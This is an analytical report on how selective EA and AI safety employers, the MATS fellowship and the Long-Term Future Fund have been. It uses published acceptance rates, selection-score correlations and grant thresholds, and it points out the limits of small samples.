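Applicants for the research job who did better in the first stage did no better on the work test. The foundation had mixed feelings about this. It wanted the stages to measure different things, but it had also hoped the first stage would identify people who would be excellent at the job.

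With only nine people, the result is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.6. For the seven operations candidates, the range is about −0.3 to 0.9. Also, only people who had done well in the first stage took the work tests, and excluding low scorers tends to shrink a correlation. When a reader asked how the reasoning test compared with everything else up to the interviews, the foundation reported correlations of 0.19 for research, based on six people, and 0.79 for operations, based on four, which is too few to justify redesigning a hiring process.

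The weak agreement among the first three measures was found in a larger group of applicants. When the same people rank rather differently on a form, a CV and a reasoning test, who gets through depends a good deal on how much weight each measure gets. The foundation had hired only two people, so it could not know which measure best predicted performance in the job.

A reader of Ball's *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), an applicant's complaint about long hiring rounds, made a related point using the SAT, the American university entrance test. The SAT has far more questions than any work test and has been refined for decades, yet chance alone can easily produce a gap of 40 to 45 points between two equally able people on a section scored from 200 to 800. The SAT probably can't identify the best reader in a large group of good ones, and an employer with a few subjectively marked exercises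 is unlikely to either. If so, a near miss is weak evidence that the winner was better.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism and the technology companies

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has published figures for 12 vacancies between January 2021 and April 2022. They included jobs for events staff, a product manager and an executive assistant, but no research posts. Seven were full hiring rounds, and five were "expressions of interest" for jobs that CEA might fill one day but wasn't actively recruiting for. CEA left out about two-thirds of the roles in its system, some because recruitment was ongoing and others because a team had kept separate records.

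Each vacancy attracted about 54 applications. In the full rounds, 48% of applicants reached at least the first stage after screening. CEA hired two people for one role, one person for each of five others and nobody for the seventh. The five expressions of interest led to no hires.

CEA originally said it hired 2.4% of applicants, but that figure excluded applications for the role it hadn't filled. A commenter objected that seven hires from seven rounds of 54 applications is 1.85%. The two percentages imply that the unfilled role alone drew about 80 applications. CEA agreed that the lower figure was more useful, since applicants can't know in advance that a round will end without a hire. Counting expressions of interest would reduce the rate to 1.1%, but CEA thought this misleading because it treated expressions of interest partly as a waiting list. For example, when it opened a full round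 for a product manager, it wrote to everyone who had expressed interest and moved those who were still interested into the round.

A longer argument followed about whether these odds were unusual. CEA had compared its search for a product manager with data from Ashby, a recruiting platform, on product manager jobs at technology companies. It had concluded that CEA might be slightly more selective but not by much. The commenter pointed out that half of the people who got offers in the Ashby data had turned them down, whereas CEA's only offer was accepted. Offers and hires therefore give different pictures:

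| | CEA product manager | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants hired | 1 in 52 | about 1 in 25 |
| Applicants offered the job | 1 in 52 | about 1 in 12 |
| Late-stage interviewees hired | 1 in 7 | 1 in 5 |
| Late-stage interviewees offered the job | 1 in 7 | 2 in 5 |

The commenter was right to use offers to estimate an applicant's chances, because someone who turns down a job still succeeded in getting it. By that measure, CEA's applicants succeeded less than a quarter as often as applicants to the technology companies in the data, which were growing fast and were probably selective themselves.

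CEA's reply instead addressed how good an applicant had to be. None of its finalists had held the title of product manager. Some people it approached declined to apply, and some well-connected acquaintances wouldn't pass on the advertisement because they thought nobody they knew would want the job. Its next search for a product manager got 113 applications, up from 52, largely because the advertisement had reached job boards outside EA. CEA expected that the person it hired in the first round would also have been a top candidate in the second. The success rate would halve between the two rounds even though the standard hadn't changed.

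Another reader suggested both that CEA's jobs were very hard to get, even for people with impressive résumés, and that CEA still had trouble attracting people who had done the same job before. This seems right, and it shows how an employer can complain of a shortage of candidates while receiving many applications. The exact ratios deserve little weight, though, because the figures in CEA's column come from one round with one hire, and a second offer would have doubled its rate.

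A product manager rejected by one technology company can apply to hundreds of others, while someone who wants to do the same work for an EA organisation may wait months for the next vacancy.

### GiveWell and other recent rounds

GiveWell's *Senior Recruiter, Research*, a 2026 job advertisement, gives the lowest published offer rate, below 0.1% of applications for its senior research roles. That is less than a tenth of the bottom of the 1–10% range that 80,000 Hours considers typical. GiveWell doesn't give the number of applications or the period they cover, so we can't tell how many offers the figure is based on.

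GiveWell isn't sure how to interpret the number either. It wants the new recruiter to find out whether it is extremely selective or is losing good candidates somewhere in the process. It also asks how well early screening scores predict performance in work trials. Its successful researchers have included economists, management consultants, doctors and primate biologists, and a résumé doesn't reliably show the thinking skills they share. Open Philanthropy borrowed GiveWell's tests in 2018 because it considered them fairer and more reliable. If GiveWell still doesn't know whether its first filter works, failing it is weak evidence that an applicant is unsuited to the job.

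Here are the rates for staff posts side by side:

| Employer and posts | Applications | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, research analysts, 2018 | unknown | 5 hires | unknown |
| Effective Altruism Foundation, two analysts, 2018 | 66 | 2 offers | 3% |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, seven full rounds, 2021–22 | about 54 per post | 7 hires | 1.85% |
| GiveWell, senior research, 2026 | unknown | unknown | below 0.1% |

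Other employers have released partial information. Rethink Priorities reported in the early 2020s that it regularly got more than 60 applications for each offer, except for management posts, which consistently drew far fewer. Its careers page still mentions a large number of highly qualified applicants but gives no figures. Fish Welfare Initiative, a young animal charity, had about 40 applications per vacancy in its first research hiring and hired 2.4% of applicants, according to *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*.

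The same blog post shows that acceptance rates can change quickly. In 2019 Charity Entrepreneurship (now Ambitious Impact), which trains people to start charities, accepted 11.7% of applicants to its training programme and left about three of its roughly 20 places empty because too few candidates were good enough. A year later it received more than ten times as many applications for the same number of places, and its acceptance rate fell below 1%.

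By 2025 Ball had applied for about 25 jobs, including some at animal welfare groups, and reported that most had drawn 300 to 400 applicants and one, at Open Philanthropy, more than 1,200. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that five hiring rounds there had each drawn 91 to 137 applicants, and recalled a record of around 500 for a recent adviser post. The two accounts don't conflict, because they cover different employers, though Ball's figures are a jobseeker's recollection and the staff member's come from rounds she ran herself.

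It is unclear how many of the 1,200 applications were serious. One commenter, who didn't claim to have seen them, was sure that more than 800 were worthless because software now fills in forms automatically. Ball thought plenty of capable people would remain even after the worthless applications were discarded. Another commenter, who hires researchers, could think of tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to employ, but found it much harder to find anyone who could set and carry out a research strategy unaided.

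Open Philanthropy held an online question-and-answer session, *AMA*, in October 2023 while it was hiring for more than 20 posts in its teams on global catastrophic risks. One staff member, speaking personally, disputed that the organization had an extremely deep supply of candidates. They said its technical AI safety posts would probably get many fewer applicants than similar jobs at AI companies, which paid more. They also guessed, without much confidence, that Open Philanthropy's hiring standard had been somewhat too high in the past.

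### Vacancies that stay open, and posts nobody sees

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal protection, has measured how often employers advertise the same job again, which doesn't require counting applicants. In the discussion of Ball's post, one of its staff reported that it had listed 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers had readvertised 18% of the roughly 380 it classed as high-impact, and 2.5% of the rest.

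This is decent evidence that some searches fail even when there are many applicants. But the high-impact group consisted of jobs at organisations with certain EA funders and jobs that required scarce skills, so Animal Advocacy Careers had partly selected for jobs that were hard to fill. An employer may also readvertise because a new hire has left. The two percentages represent about 68 jobs in the high-impact group and 65 in the rest. Ball knew of two other people with experience at EA organisations who had at least one of the supposedly scarce skills and were still looking for work in animal advocacy.

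Repeat applicants inflate the published counts. Ball's search alone added about 25 applications to employers' totals, and CEA counted people once for each of its roles they applied for. The counts also leave out applicants who find work elsewhere. When CEA advertised for a copyeditor in 2019, it hired one of 183 applicants, but the person in charge referred several other strong applicants to jobs elsewhere and suggested that one in 61 might be a fairer estimate of the success rate.

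Some hiring rounds never become public. By early 2019 Open Philanthropy was already recruiting more research analysts, but Karnofsky mentions that it hadn't advertised the round and wasn't taking new applications. It planned to try out far fewer people than in 2018. Candidates it already knew may have had much better odds than the 2018 figures suggest, but everyone else had no chance.

A research job can also disappear because the host institution blocks it. By its own account, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute faced growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, and in 2020 the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. More donations or better applicants wouldn't have lifted the freeze, though Todd had worried in 2015 that the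 institute might not find enough good researchers to spend its grants on. At least three of the 20 positions listed in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* had been at the institute.

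## What fellowship records show about entry into AI safety research

Employers trust what they have seen of a person's work more than a résumé or an interview, but it can take them months to see enough. A fellowship gives a mentor those months, usually at someone else's expense. MATS, for example, pays its fellows, and its mentors volunteer their time. Many mentors work at places newcomers hope to join, and MATS's advertisements list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute among them. Afterwards, a mentor can hire the fellow or recommend them to colleagues. Fellowships have become the usual way into the field largely because people without contacts have few other ways to get such a recommendation, so much of the selection happens before any employer advertises a job.

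### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed record of this sorting is a set of 31 short reports (MATS, 2026), dated 10 May. The website doesn't list a publisher, but the reports almost certainly come from MATS, because they use its internal records and recommend changes to its next admissions round. Notes in the reports suggest that an AI coding assistant did some of the work. The written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables, which are safer to rely on.

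The counts below come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People | Share of applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentor stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a test, interview or ranking from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
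| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

MATS applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more research tracks. A language model then removed 212 people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Next, language models graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and MATS used the scores to decide who went forward. Another 1,187 people did not advance. Almost two-thirds of applicants therefore never reached the mentors' review, mainly because of a model's grading. The rest applied to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. The 63 ranked applicants who didn't get an offer went on a waiting list.

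About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models. Their score was a weighted average:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Mathematics made up 7% of the total mark, less than half the weight of soft skills. MATS left the research mark unchanged if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

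Under the summer formula, an astrophysicist with the top mark of 4 for research skills, but in a distant field, would get 0.50 × 4 × 0.60 = 1.2 points. A machine-learning researcher with a mark of 3 for directly relevant work would get 0.50 × 3 × 1 = 1.5. In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS welcomes technical researchers who have never done machine learning. Such people could get in under the summer formula, but they were at a considerable disadvantage.

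Of the people who chose the empirical track, 6.4% got an offer, compared with 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy. Many people chose several tracks, and only 17 of the policy applicants got offers, so the difference may not last. Still, employers' reports that they lack people with policy experience aren't enough reason to assume that policy is the easier way in.

About a quarter of applicants had applied to MATS before. According to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Most of the gap arose before the mentor stage. They may have improved since their last attempt, or the weaker applicants may simply have given up. Applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation were also about 12 percentage points more likely to be on a mentor's list than those without one. (The same report counts 1,064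 people at the mentor stage, not 804, without explaining the difference.)

### What the score predicted

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tests how well the score distinguishes applicants whom a mentor ranked from those whom no mentor ranked. When one applicant was picked at random from each group across the empirical track, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

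This figure flatters the score, because MATS had already used it to decide whom the mentors would consider. Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors, it was right 68% of the time. That is useful, but far from decisive. Mentors ranked 3% or fewer of the applicants in each of the bottom three fifths by score, 8.4% in the next fifth and 28.7% in the top fifth. A low score nearly ruled people out, while a high score still left about seven in ten without a place on any list. (The accompanying text gives the top tenth a 60–70% chance of being ranked. This is impossible, since it would mean more ranked people in the top tenth than in the whole top fifth.)

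The score was even less closely related to the order of each mentor's list, which matters because offers went to the people at the top. Across the 25 lists in MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the correlation between score and position ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of +0.20. Some mentors may have wanted qualities that the formula did not measure. But the lists had only 5 to 24 people, and with five people, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.5 in either direction.

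Mentors' choices are also only predictions of who will do good research. For three successive earlier cohorts, MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on a commercial coding test with the ratings that mentors later gave those who became fellows. In each cohort, applicants with higher scores were clearly more likely to get in. Among those admitted, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, or roughly zero.

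MATS considers this result robust and recommends giving the coding test less weight or dropping it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the comparison covers only the 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort who had both results. Fellows admitted despite a poor coding score probably impressed the reviewers in another way, and that strength may have made up for weaker coding during the fellowship. The test could therefore not correlate with performance among fellows and still be good at identifying applicants who would have struggled.

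Together, all the measured features of an application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three MATS cohorts. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that the process can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Some of the explained variation is probably due to chance, because each cohort had only about 60 fellows and there were several features to fit. However, leaving out rejected applicants lowers the figures.

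### Why the acceptance rates don't line up

MATS reports that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who began the process, but the rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage.

| Round | What counts as an application | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | not specified | not specified | 33% |
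| MATS, summer 2025 | everyone who entered the first stage | not specified | 4.3% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | people who completed all stages | not specified | about 7% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 applicants | 126 offers | 5.7% |
| ERA, 2023 | 631 applications | 31 places | 4.9% |
| ERA, 2023 | 556 people | 31 places | 5.6% |

It is therefore unclear whether MATS became easier or harder to enter between 2025 and 2026, because the acceptance rate rose compared with 4.3% but fell compared with 7%. MATS compares the 2026 applications with completed applications from earlier years, which suggests 7% is the better comparison, but it also reorganised the whole process between the two years. The fall since 2022 is much too large to be explained by differences in definition.

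The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) ran a summer fellowship in Cambridge that covered several causes. Its *Hiring Retrospective* reports that 294 of the applications were for AI governance or technical AI work. ERA interviewed 80 people. It had expected to fill about 20 places, but the applications were so good that it added remote places and took 31. The original cut-off would have excluded about eleven people whom ERA was glad to have. Interviews also changed the ranking of candidates considerably.

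MATS has also become more selective about mentors. It accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for the winter 2026 programme. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors wanted 223 fellows between them, when MATS expected to have about 80 places. Many willing researchers therefore got no fellows through MATS, even though employers complain of too few supervisors. MATS staff regard strong mentors as much rarer than strong fellows, so they may have rejected some of these researchers for quality. But places were also limited, and better mentors alone wouldn't have added more places.

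### Better fellows, or people better at getting in?

After the summer 2025 round, MATS's staff argued online with a critic who hires people in the field. The staff maintained that MATS's bar had risen with every programme for four years, and cited the falling acceptance rate. The critic thought it obvious that the median participant had got worse, and claimed that half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of a recent programme. The staff believed this claim was wrong.

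The critic argued that because a MATS place can lead to some of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs in the world, the programme attracts people who mainly want those jobs and who learn to display whatever the selectors reward. More applications from such people would lower the acceptance rate, but so would more applications from excellent and sincere people, so the rate doesn't show whether the critic is right.

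MATS also pointed to mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores, which it said had risen consistently. The coding scores are poor evidence because they were only weakly related to mentors' ratings. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average mentor ratings of 7.20 out of 10 in summer 2024, 7.34 the following winter, 7.16 in summer 2025 and 7.52 in the next cohort. These averages show neither a steady rise nor a decline, but they don't cover the early cohorts that the critic preferred.

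Average ratings could also stay level while the kind of fellow changed. The critic suspected that newer mentors mostly wanted machine-learning skill and rated people who had it highly. The critic therefore asked for each mentor's ratings over time. MATS largely agreed about what its mentors wanted, but saw it as a strength. It attributed the change the critic had noticed to a shift from theoretical to experimental research.

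The records give the critic some support, because fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts). The earlier caution applies here too, since MATS may have admitted some weaker coders for their strong commitment to the mission.

A researcher who has mentored at MATS had a different complaint, that most of the projects at a recent cohort's poster session seemed shallow, perhaps because three months is short and fellows need something visible for their next application. This mentor had started choosing people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking. MATS has probably become better at finding people who can run experiments, and the original critic is probably right that some of the earlier fellows' interest in strategy has been lost. The two sides mostly disagree about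 which kind of person the field needs more.

### Where former fellows go

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together these groups make up 78%, but independent research is often much less secure than a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

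Only 46% of alumni replied. If none of the rest were doing alignment work, the true share would be about 36%, and if all of them were, it would be about 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people whose plans had worked out may have been more willing to reply.

In more recent advertisements, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In a call sent to a mailing list, it limits the figure to people who graduated before 2025. This matters to people applying now because it excludes the fellows who entered the most crowded job market.

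Another MATS survey, in 2025, drew 123 replies, again from people who chose to answer. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. So for many of them, MATS was valuable partly because it made their existing ability easier for employers to see.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay compiled profiles of more than 600 current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. The share was about 20% for ERA and 7% for MATS, which suggests that some people use ERA as a step towards more senior programmes. A second fellowship isn't necessarily a failure, since changing careers may take six months of training rather than three.

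None of these figures measures the effect of a fellowship. MATS picks the strongest applicants, and many of them would probably have done well anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come without a stipend, and people that determined might have found another way into the field. But one respondent said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wouldn't exist without MATS. Such testimony is some evidence of an effect, though respondents can only guess what would have happened without the fellowship.

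Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group. An audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including those run by MATS, Anthropic and Constellation, found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants. Its evaluator proposed comparing the last few people accepted with the first few rejected. MATS's 63 waitlisted applicants from summer 2026, excluding any who later got a place, would be a natural group to follow.

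Others suggested choosing at random among the best applicants. MATS objected that mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, that useful results would take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that the field has little time to spare. These objections don't apply to looking up what past applicants did next. However, such a comparison would provide little evidence about the top few fellows, who may produce most of a programme's value but may also have needed the programme least.

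MATS mainly claims to bring people into AI safety sooner, which a count of alumni working in the field can't test. ERA considered favoring applicants with no other good options, since a place would make more difference to them. It decided not to ask applicants about their alternatives, because asking would have given them a reason to understate their options.

### Applicants and paid posts

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for five cohorts. Applications to the summer cohorts rose 23% from 1,184 in 2024 to 1,454 in 2025, then 52% to 2,210 in 2026.

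Some of the increase may be because applications have become easier to write. In MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, a detection program flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of the summer 2026 applicants whose text it analysed. Such programs make mistakes, and someone who used AI to polish their English may still be a serious applicant. But people who can write answers faster with AI can also apply to more places.

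Estimates of the workforce are rougher. The EA Forum post *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. Of the 2025 total, 600 were in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other work. The fitted growth rate for technical staff is 21% a year, close to the growth in MATS applications between the summers of 2024 and 2025. If technical posts kept growing at that rate, applications began to grow much faster than posts only in 2026.

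The workforce count is too low in some places and too high in others. The author used an AI tool to find organisations and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Commenters pointed out that this leaves out many academics and others who do safety work at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. But a researcher at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 staff thought only about a quarter of the institute's work was relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

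The number of new posts matters more to a newcomer than the size of the workforce. At 21% annual growth, a technical workforce of about 620 would add roughly 130 posts a year, and departures would open others. MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026. If each took about 120 people, MATS alone would produce about 360 fellows a year, although not all of them do technical work.

The number of advertised jobs is more encouraging. 80,000 Hours' job board listed 3,654 posts in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026. About 43% called for research skills, or some 520 a year, including jobs at AI companies and in government. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. Fewer will be looking for work, because some are students or have jobs to return to, and others will do two programmes that year. But many of the advertised posts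 require more experience than a fellowship provides.

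## What grantmakers' records show about independent funding

People who finish a fellowship without a job offer can ask a funder to pay for their research directly. Until it closed in 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a well-known place to ask, because anyone could apply without an introduction. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million. Its managers also published acceptance rates, scoring rules and sample cases, which show most of how the fund handled an application.

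### From application to payment

In 2023, a software engineer who wanted six months' pay to do AI safety research could apply for it quickly. EA Funds offers grants of $1,000 to $500,000 through an application that takes less than an hour (*Get funding for your high-impact project*). Grants near the top of that range were rare at its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) puts the average grant at $34,600, and one of its readers calculated that about 90% of grants were between $2,000 and $169,000.

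The fund first discarded applications unrelated to its purpose, such as requests from animal shelters. It called these desk rejections. One manager, the principal investigator, then assessed each remaining application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold, which was 2.9 in August 2023.

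Most of the fund's managers had another job and gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week. By mid-2023, most applications were reviewed by only one manager, and the chair, Asya Bergal, gave a second opinion.

The scores were also rougher than they look. Managers mainly tried to judge whether a grant would reach the threshold, so they didn't score precisely when the answer was obvious. One guessed that managers wrote out a cost-effectiveness calculation for 5–20% of grants. Another usually compared the application with a grant that only just deserved funding. If our engineer cost three times as much as that grant, this manager would ask whether three such grants would do more good.

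When managers disagreed, they sometimes held a vote. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people entering AI safety. The investigator strongly supported it, but two others who had studied it weren't convinced and worried that the group was spread across too many projects. The grant passed. The fund tended to approve grants when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because it expected most of its impact to come from a few big successes that a cautious consensus might miss.

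Averaging scores only partly achieves this. With a threshold of 2.9, scores of 5, 2 and 2 pass with an average of 3.0, while three scores of 2.5 fail. But scores of 5, 0 and 0 average 1.7, so an enthusiast needed either colleagues who were at least mildly positive or a vote.

When setting pay, managers often aimed for about 70% of what the person would earn in industry, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023. An engineer who could earn $150,000 a year would get about $52,500 for six months. Managers were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought that self-employed people need 20–40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If that's right, a grant at 70% of an industry salary is equivalent to earning 50–58% of that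 salary as an employee.

An approved application still had to pass legal checks. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a sister fund with the same scoring system, sends approved grants to other reviewers who know charity law. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, almost all of these grants pass, and the recipient then signs the paperwork with an administrator.

The checks rarely stopped a grant, but they could delay it. EA Funds suspended all due diligence and payments for two months in mid-2025 while CEA separated from its parent organisation, Effective Ventures. Managers could keep evaluating applications, but anyone whose paperwork wasn't complete by 10 June had to wait until at least August for money. One applicant, whose recommendation had arrived on 31 May, wrote in to ask whether they would have to wait. After the pause, EA Funds prioritised registered charities at the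 LTFF "for operational reasons" and asked individuals to allow extra time, while still stating on the same web page that it usually made grants within 21 days.

The typical wait for a decision was longer than that even before the pause. Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of applicants waited more than 29 days. By mid-2023 the average was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. One person who had applied in April 2023 emailed twice over four months without a reply, and received an apology after complaining in public. In 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund went back to fixed rounds, partly to make waits predictable. Applications to the first round were due by 15 February, and applicants could expect an answer by 31 March and usually the money by 30 April.

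Larger funders aren't necessarily faster. At Open Philanthropy, legal approval and payment typically took about a month after the decision, and occasionally three to six months or more.

After six months, our engineer would have had to apply again. Some people repeatedly succeeded in getting more funding. Logan Smith, who builds tools for understanding how language models work internally, received $40,000 every six months for two years. The fund supported Alexander Turner's alignment research from 2019 onwards, with grants of about $30,000 a year at first and an approved stipend of $220,000 in 2023. Habryka was sceptical of Turner's research direction but recommended that stipend because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected.

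But good work on one grant didn't guarantee the next. In late 2023 the fund narrowly turned down an applicant who had asked for nine months of funding to build lie detectors for language models. The applicant's earlier, smaller grant had gone fairly well, though it wasn't among the best 5%. (The fund changed details of this and the other borderline cases it published, to protect applicants' identities.) Someone with an 80% chance of each renewal would have about a 50% chance of getting the three renewals needed to stay funded for two years on six-month grants.

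### How acceptance rates changed

In 2020 the LTFF funded 34 of 211 applications, about 16%. Applicants' chances were much better in 2022 and much worse again from 2023. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* (Zhang, Parikh and Bescelli, 2024) gives similar figures for a fund that pays for community projects, and Zhang gives them for the Animal Welfare Fund.

| Fund | Period | Accepted, without desk rejections | Accepted, all applications | Grants paid | Total paid |
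|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | January 2022 – April 2023 | 50.0% | 37.4% | 327 | $12.16 million |
| LTFF | May 2023 – March 2024 | 23.7% | 19.3% | 141 | $5.36 million |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | June 2023 – March 2024 | 28.3% | 18.4% | 41 | $1.39 million |
| Animal Welfare Fund | May 2022 – March 2024 | 27.1% | 16.2% | 109 | $6.94 million |

The LTFF's rate halved for two reasons. It had less money for each application after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors, collapsed in November 2022. Applications also rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

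The fund responded by raising its bar. An application needed an average score of about 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and then 2.9. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the first increase would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. In the summer of 2023 they also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of grants still above the bar. The bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to its early-2023 level by the following spring. An application that deserved a 2.7 would have succeeded in mid-2022, failed in September 2023 and probably succeeded in April 2024.

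These percentages are only a rough guide to an applicant's chances. The monthly averages imply that almost 1,200 applications arrived between January 2022 and April 2023, but 327 grants at an acceptance rate of 37.4% imply only about 870 decisions. The remaining applicants had presumably withdrawn, gone to another funder or not yet heard back. If we include them, roughly 28% of applications led to a payment in that period.

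Comparing funds by their acceptance rates is even harder. One LTFF manager pointed out that the FTX Future Fund accepted about 4% of applications in 2022, even though its standard was, if anything, lower than the LTFF's in 2023, because it attracted a different mix of applicants. The popular blog Astral Codex Ten runs its own grant programme for all sorts of projects. Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or 6.4%, but we can't conclude from this that the programme was three times as strict as the LTFF.

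Grant applications were nevertheless much more likely to succeed than job applications. Even the LTFF's acceptance rate of 19.3% is about ten times CEA's hiring rate of 1.85%. An employer with one vacancy can hire only one applicant, but a fund can approve every application above its bar until the money runs out. However, a grantee may have to compete for funding again in six months, while someone who gets a job usually doesn't have to reapply for it.

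### On either side of the bar

Zhang and Parikh wanted to show donors what their donations would fund. They ranked six months of real applications by score, worked out which the fund could afford at different budgets, and combined details from the applications into fictional cases. The bar of 2.9 corresponded to a budget between $1 million and $5 million.

| Applicant and request | Cost | Cost per month | Half-year budget needed |
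|---|---|---|---|
| Highly recommended computer science PhD, a year studying how advanced models fail | $55,000 | $4,600 | $100,000 |
| Physics PhD student, four months to move into AI safety | $7,500 | $1,900 | $1 million |
| Machine-learning PhD, a year on a new way to interpret models | $120,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Gifted machine-learning master's graduate, nine months' work with a senior researcher | $75,000 | $8,300 | $5 million |
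| Computer science PhD whose earlier training grant had led to little, a year on a new topic | $85,000 | $7,100 | $7.5 million |
| Junior software engineer, six months at a well-known research institution | $40,000 | $6,700 | $10 million |

The physics student and the researcher whose earlier grant had led to little both wanted to move into a new area, but only the student cleared the 2.9 bar. The student was asking for less than a tenth as much money and hadn't had a grant that went badly. An expensive application could still pass, as the machine-learning PhD's did at $10,000 a month. The master's graduate might have passed or failed in August 2023, and would probably have passed a few months earlier. The junior engineer would have failed even at the lowest bar the fund had ever set.

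Linchuan Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a top university who wants funding for a 6 to 12 month research project. A fairly prominent researcher may be mentoring the applicant and may like the project, but the fund's managers don't like it. The applicant has attended some reading groups and seems more capable than average, but has "nothing exceptional" to show. Zhang thought this applicant would fall slightly below the 2.5 bar and slightly above the bar used before November 2022. The applicant's chances would improve with a stronger record, more signs of dedication or exceptional talent, and would fall with any hint of dishonesty.

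The applicants whom the LTFF narrowly rejected in late 2023 were often impressive. One was a software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies, who had asked for $50,000, half their previous salary, to spend six months moving into AI safety. When asked how such applicants differed from those it funded, the LTFF said that applications just above the bar looked "pretty similar" and that quality didn't drop sharply around it. A narrow rejection, like a near miss for a job, was weak evidence that an applicant wasn't good enough.

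A year later the Long-Term Future Fund published another set of borderline cases without saying which it had funded. One applicant had papers at major machine-learning conferences and had expanded a volunteer programme from 20 people to more than 150. The applicant requested $60,000 for six months' research on detecting deception in language models.

Asking for less money could help, and the fund fairly regularly offered people less than they had requested. But many applicants had well-paid alternatives, and a 20% cut often made the grant unattractive.

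### Why the fund closed

By 2026 the LTFF's managers could expect much more money to become available for AI safety, but they decided to close the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gave several reasons and stressed that his colleagues might not agree with all of them.

Other funders had begun making many small grants for technical AI safety, policy and career changes, so the LTFF mattered less than it had in 2017. Its managers also had other work they considered more valuable. The fund had always relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, on the theory that this gave them better judgement. Parikh doubted that full-time grantmakers would develop equally deep views. The managers also thought it wrong to hand the fund's name to a new team, because donors had trusted them in particular.

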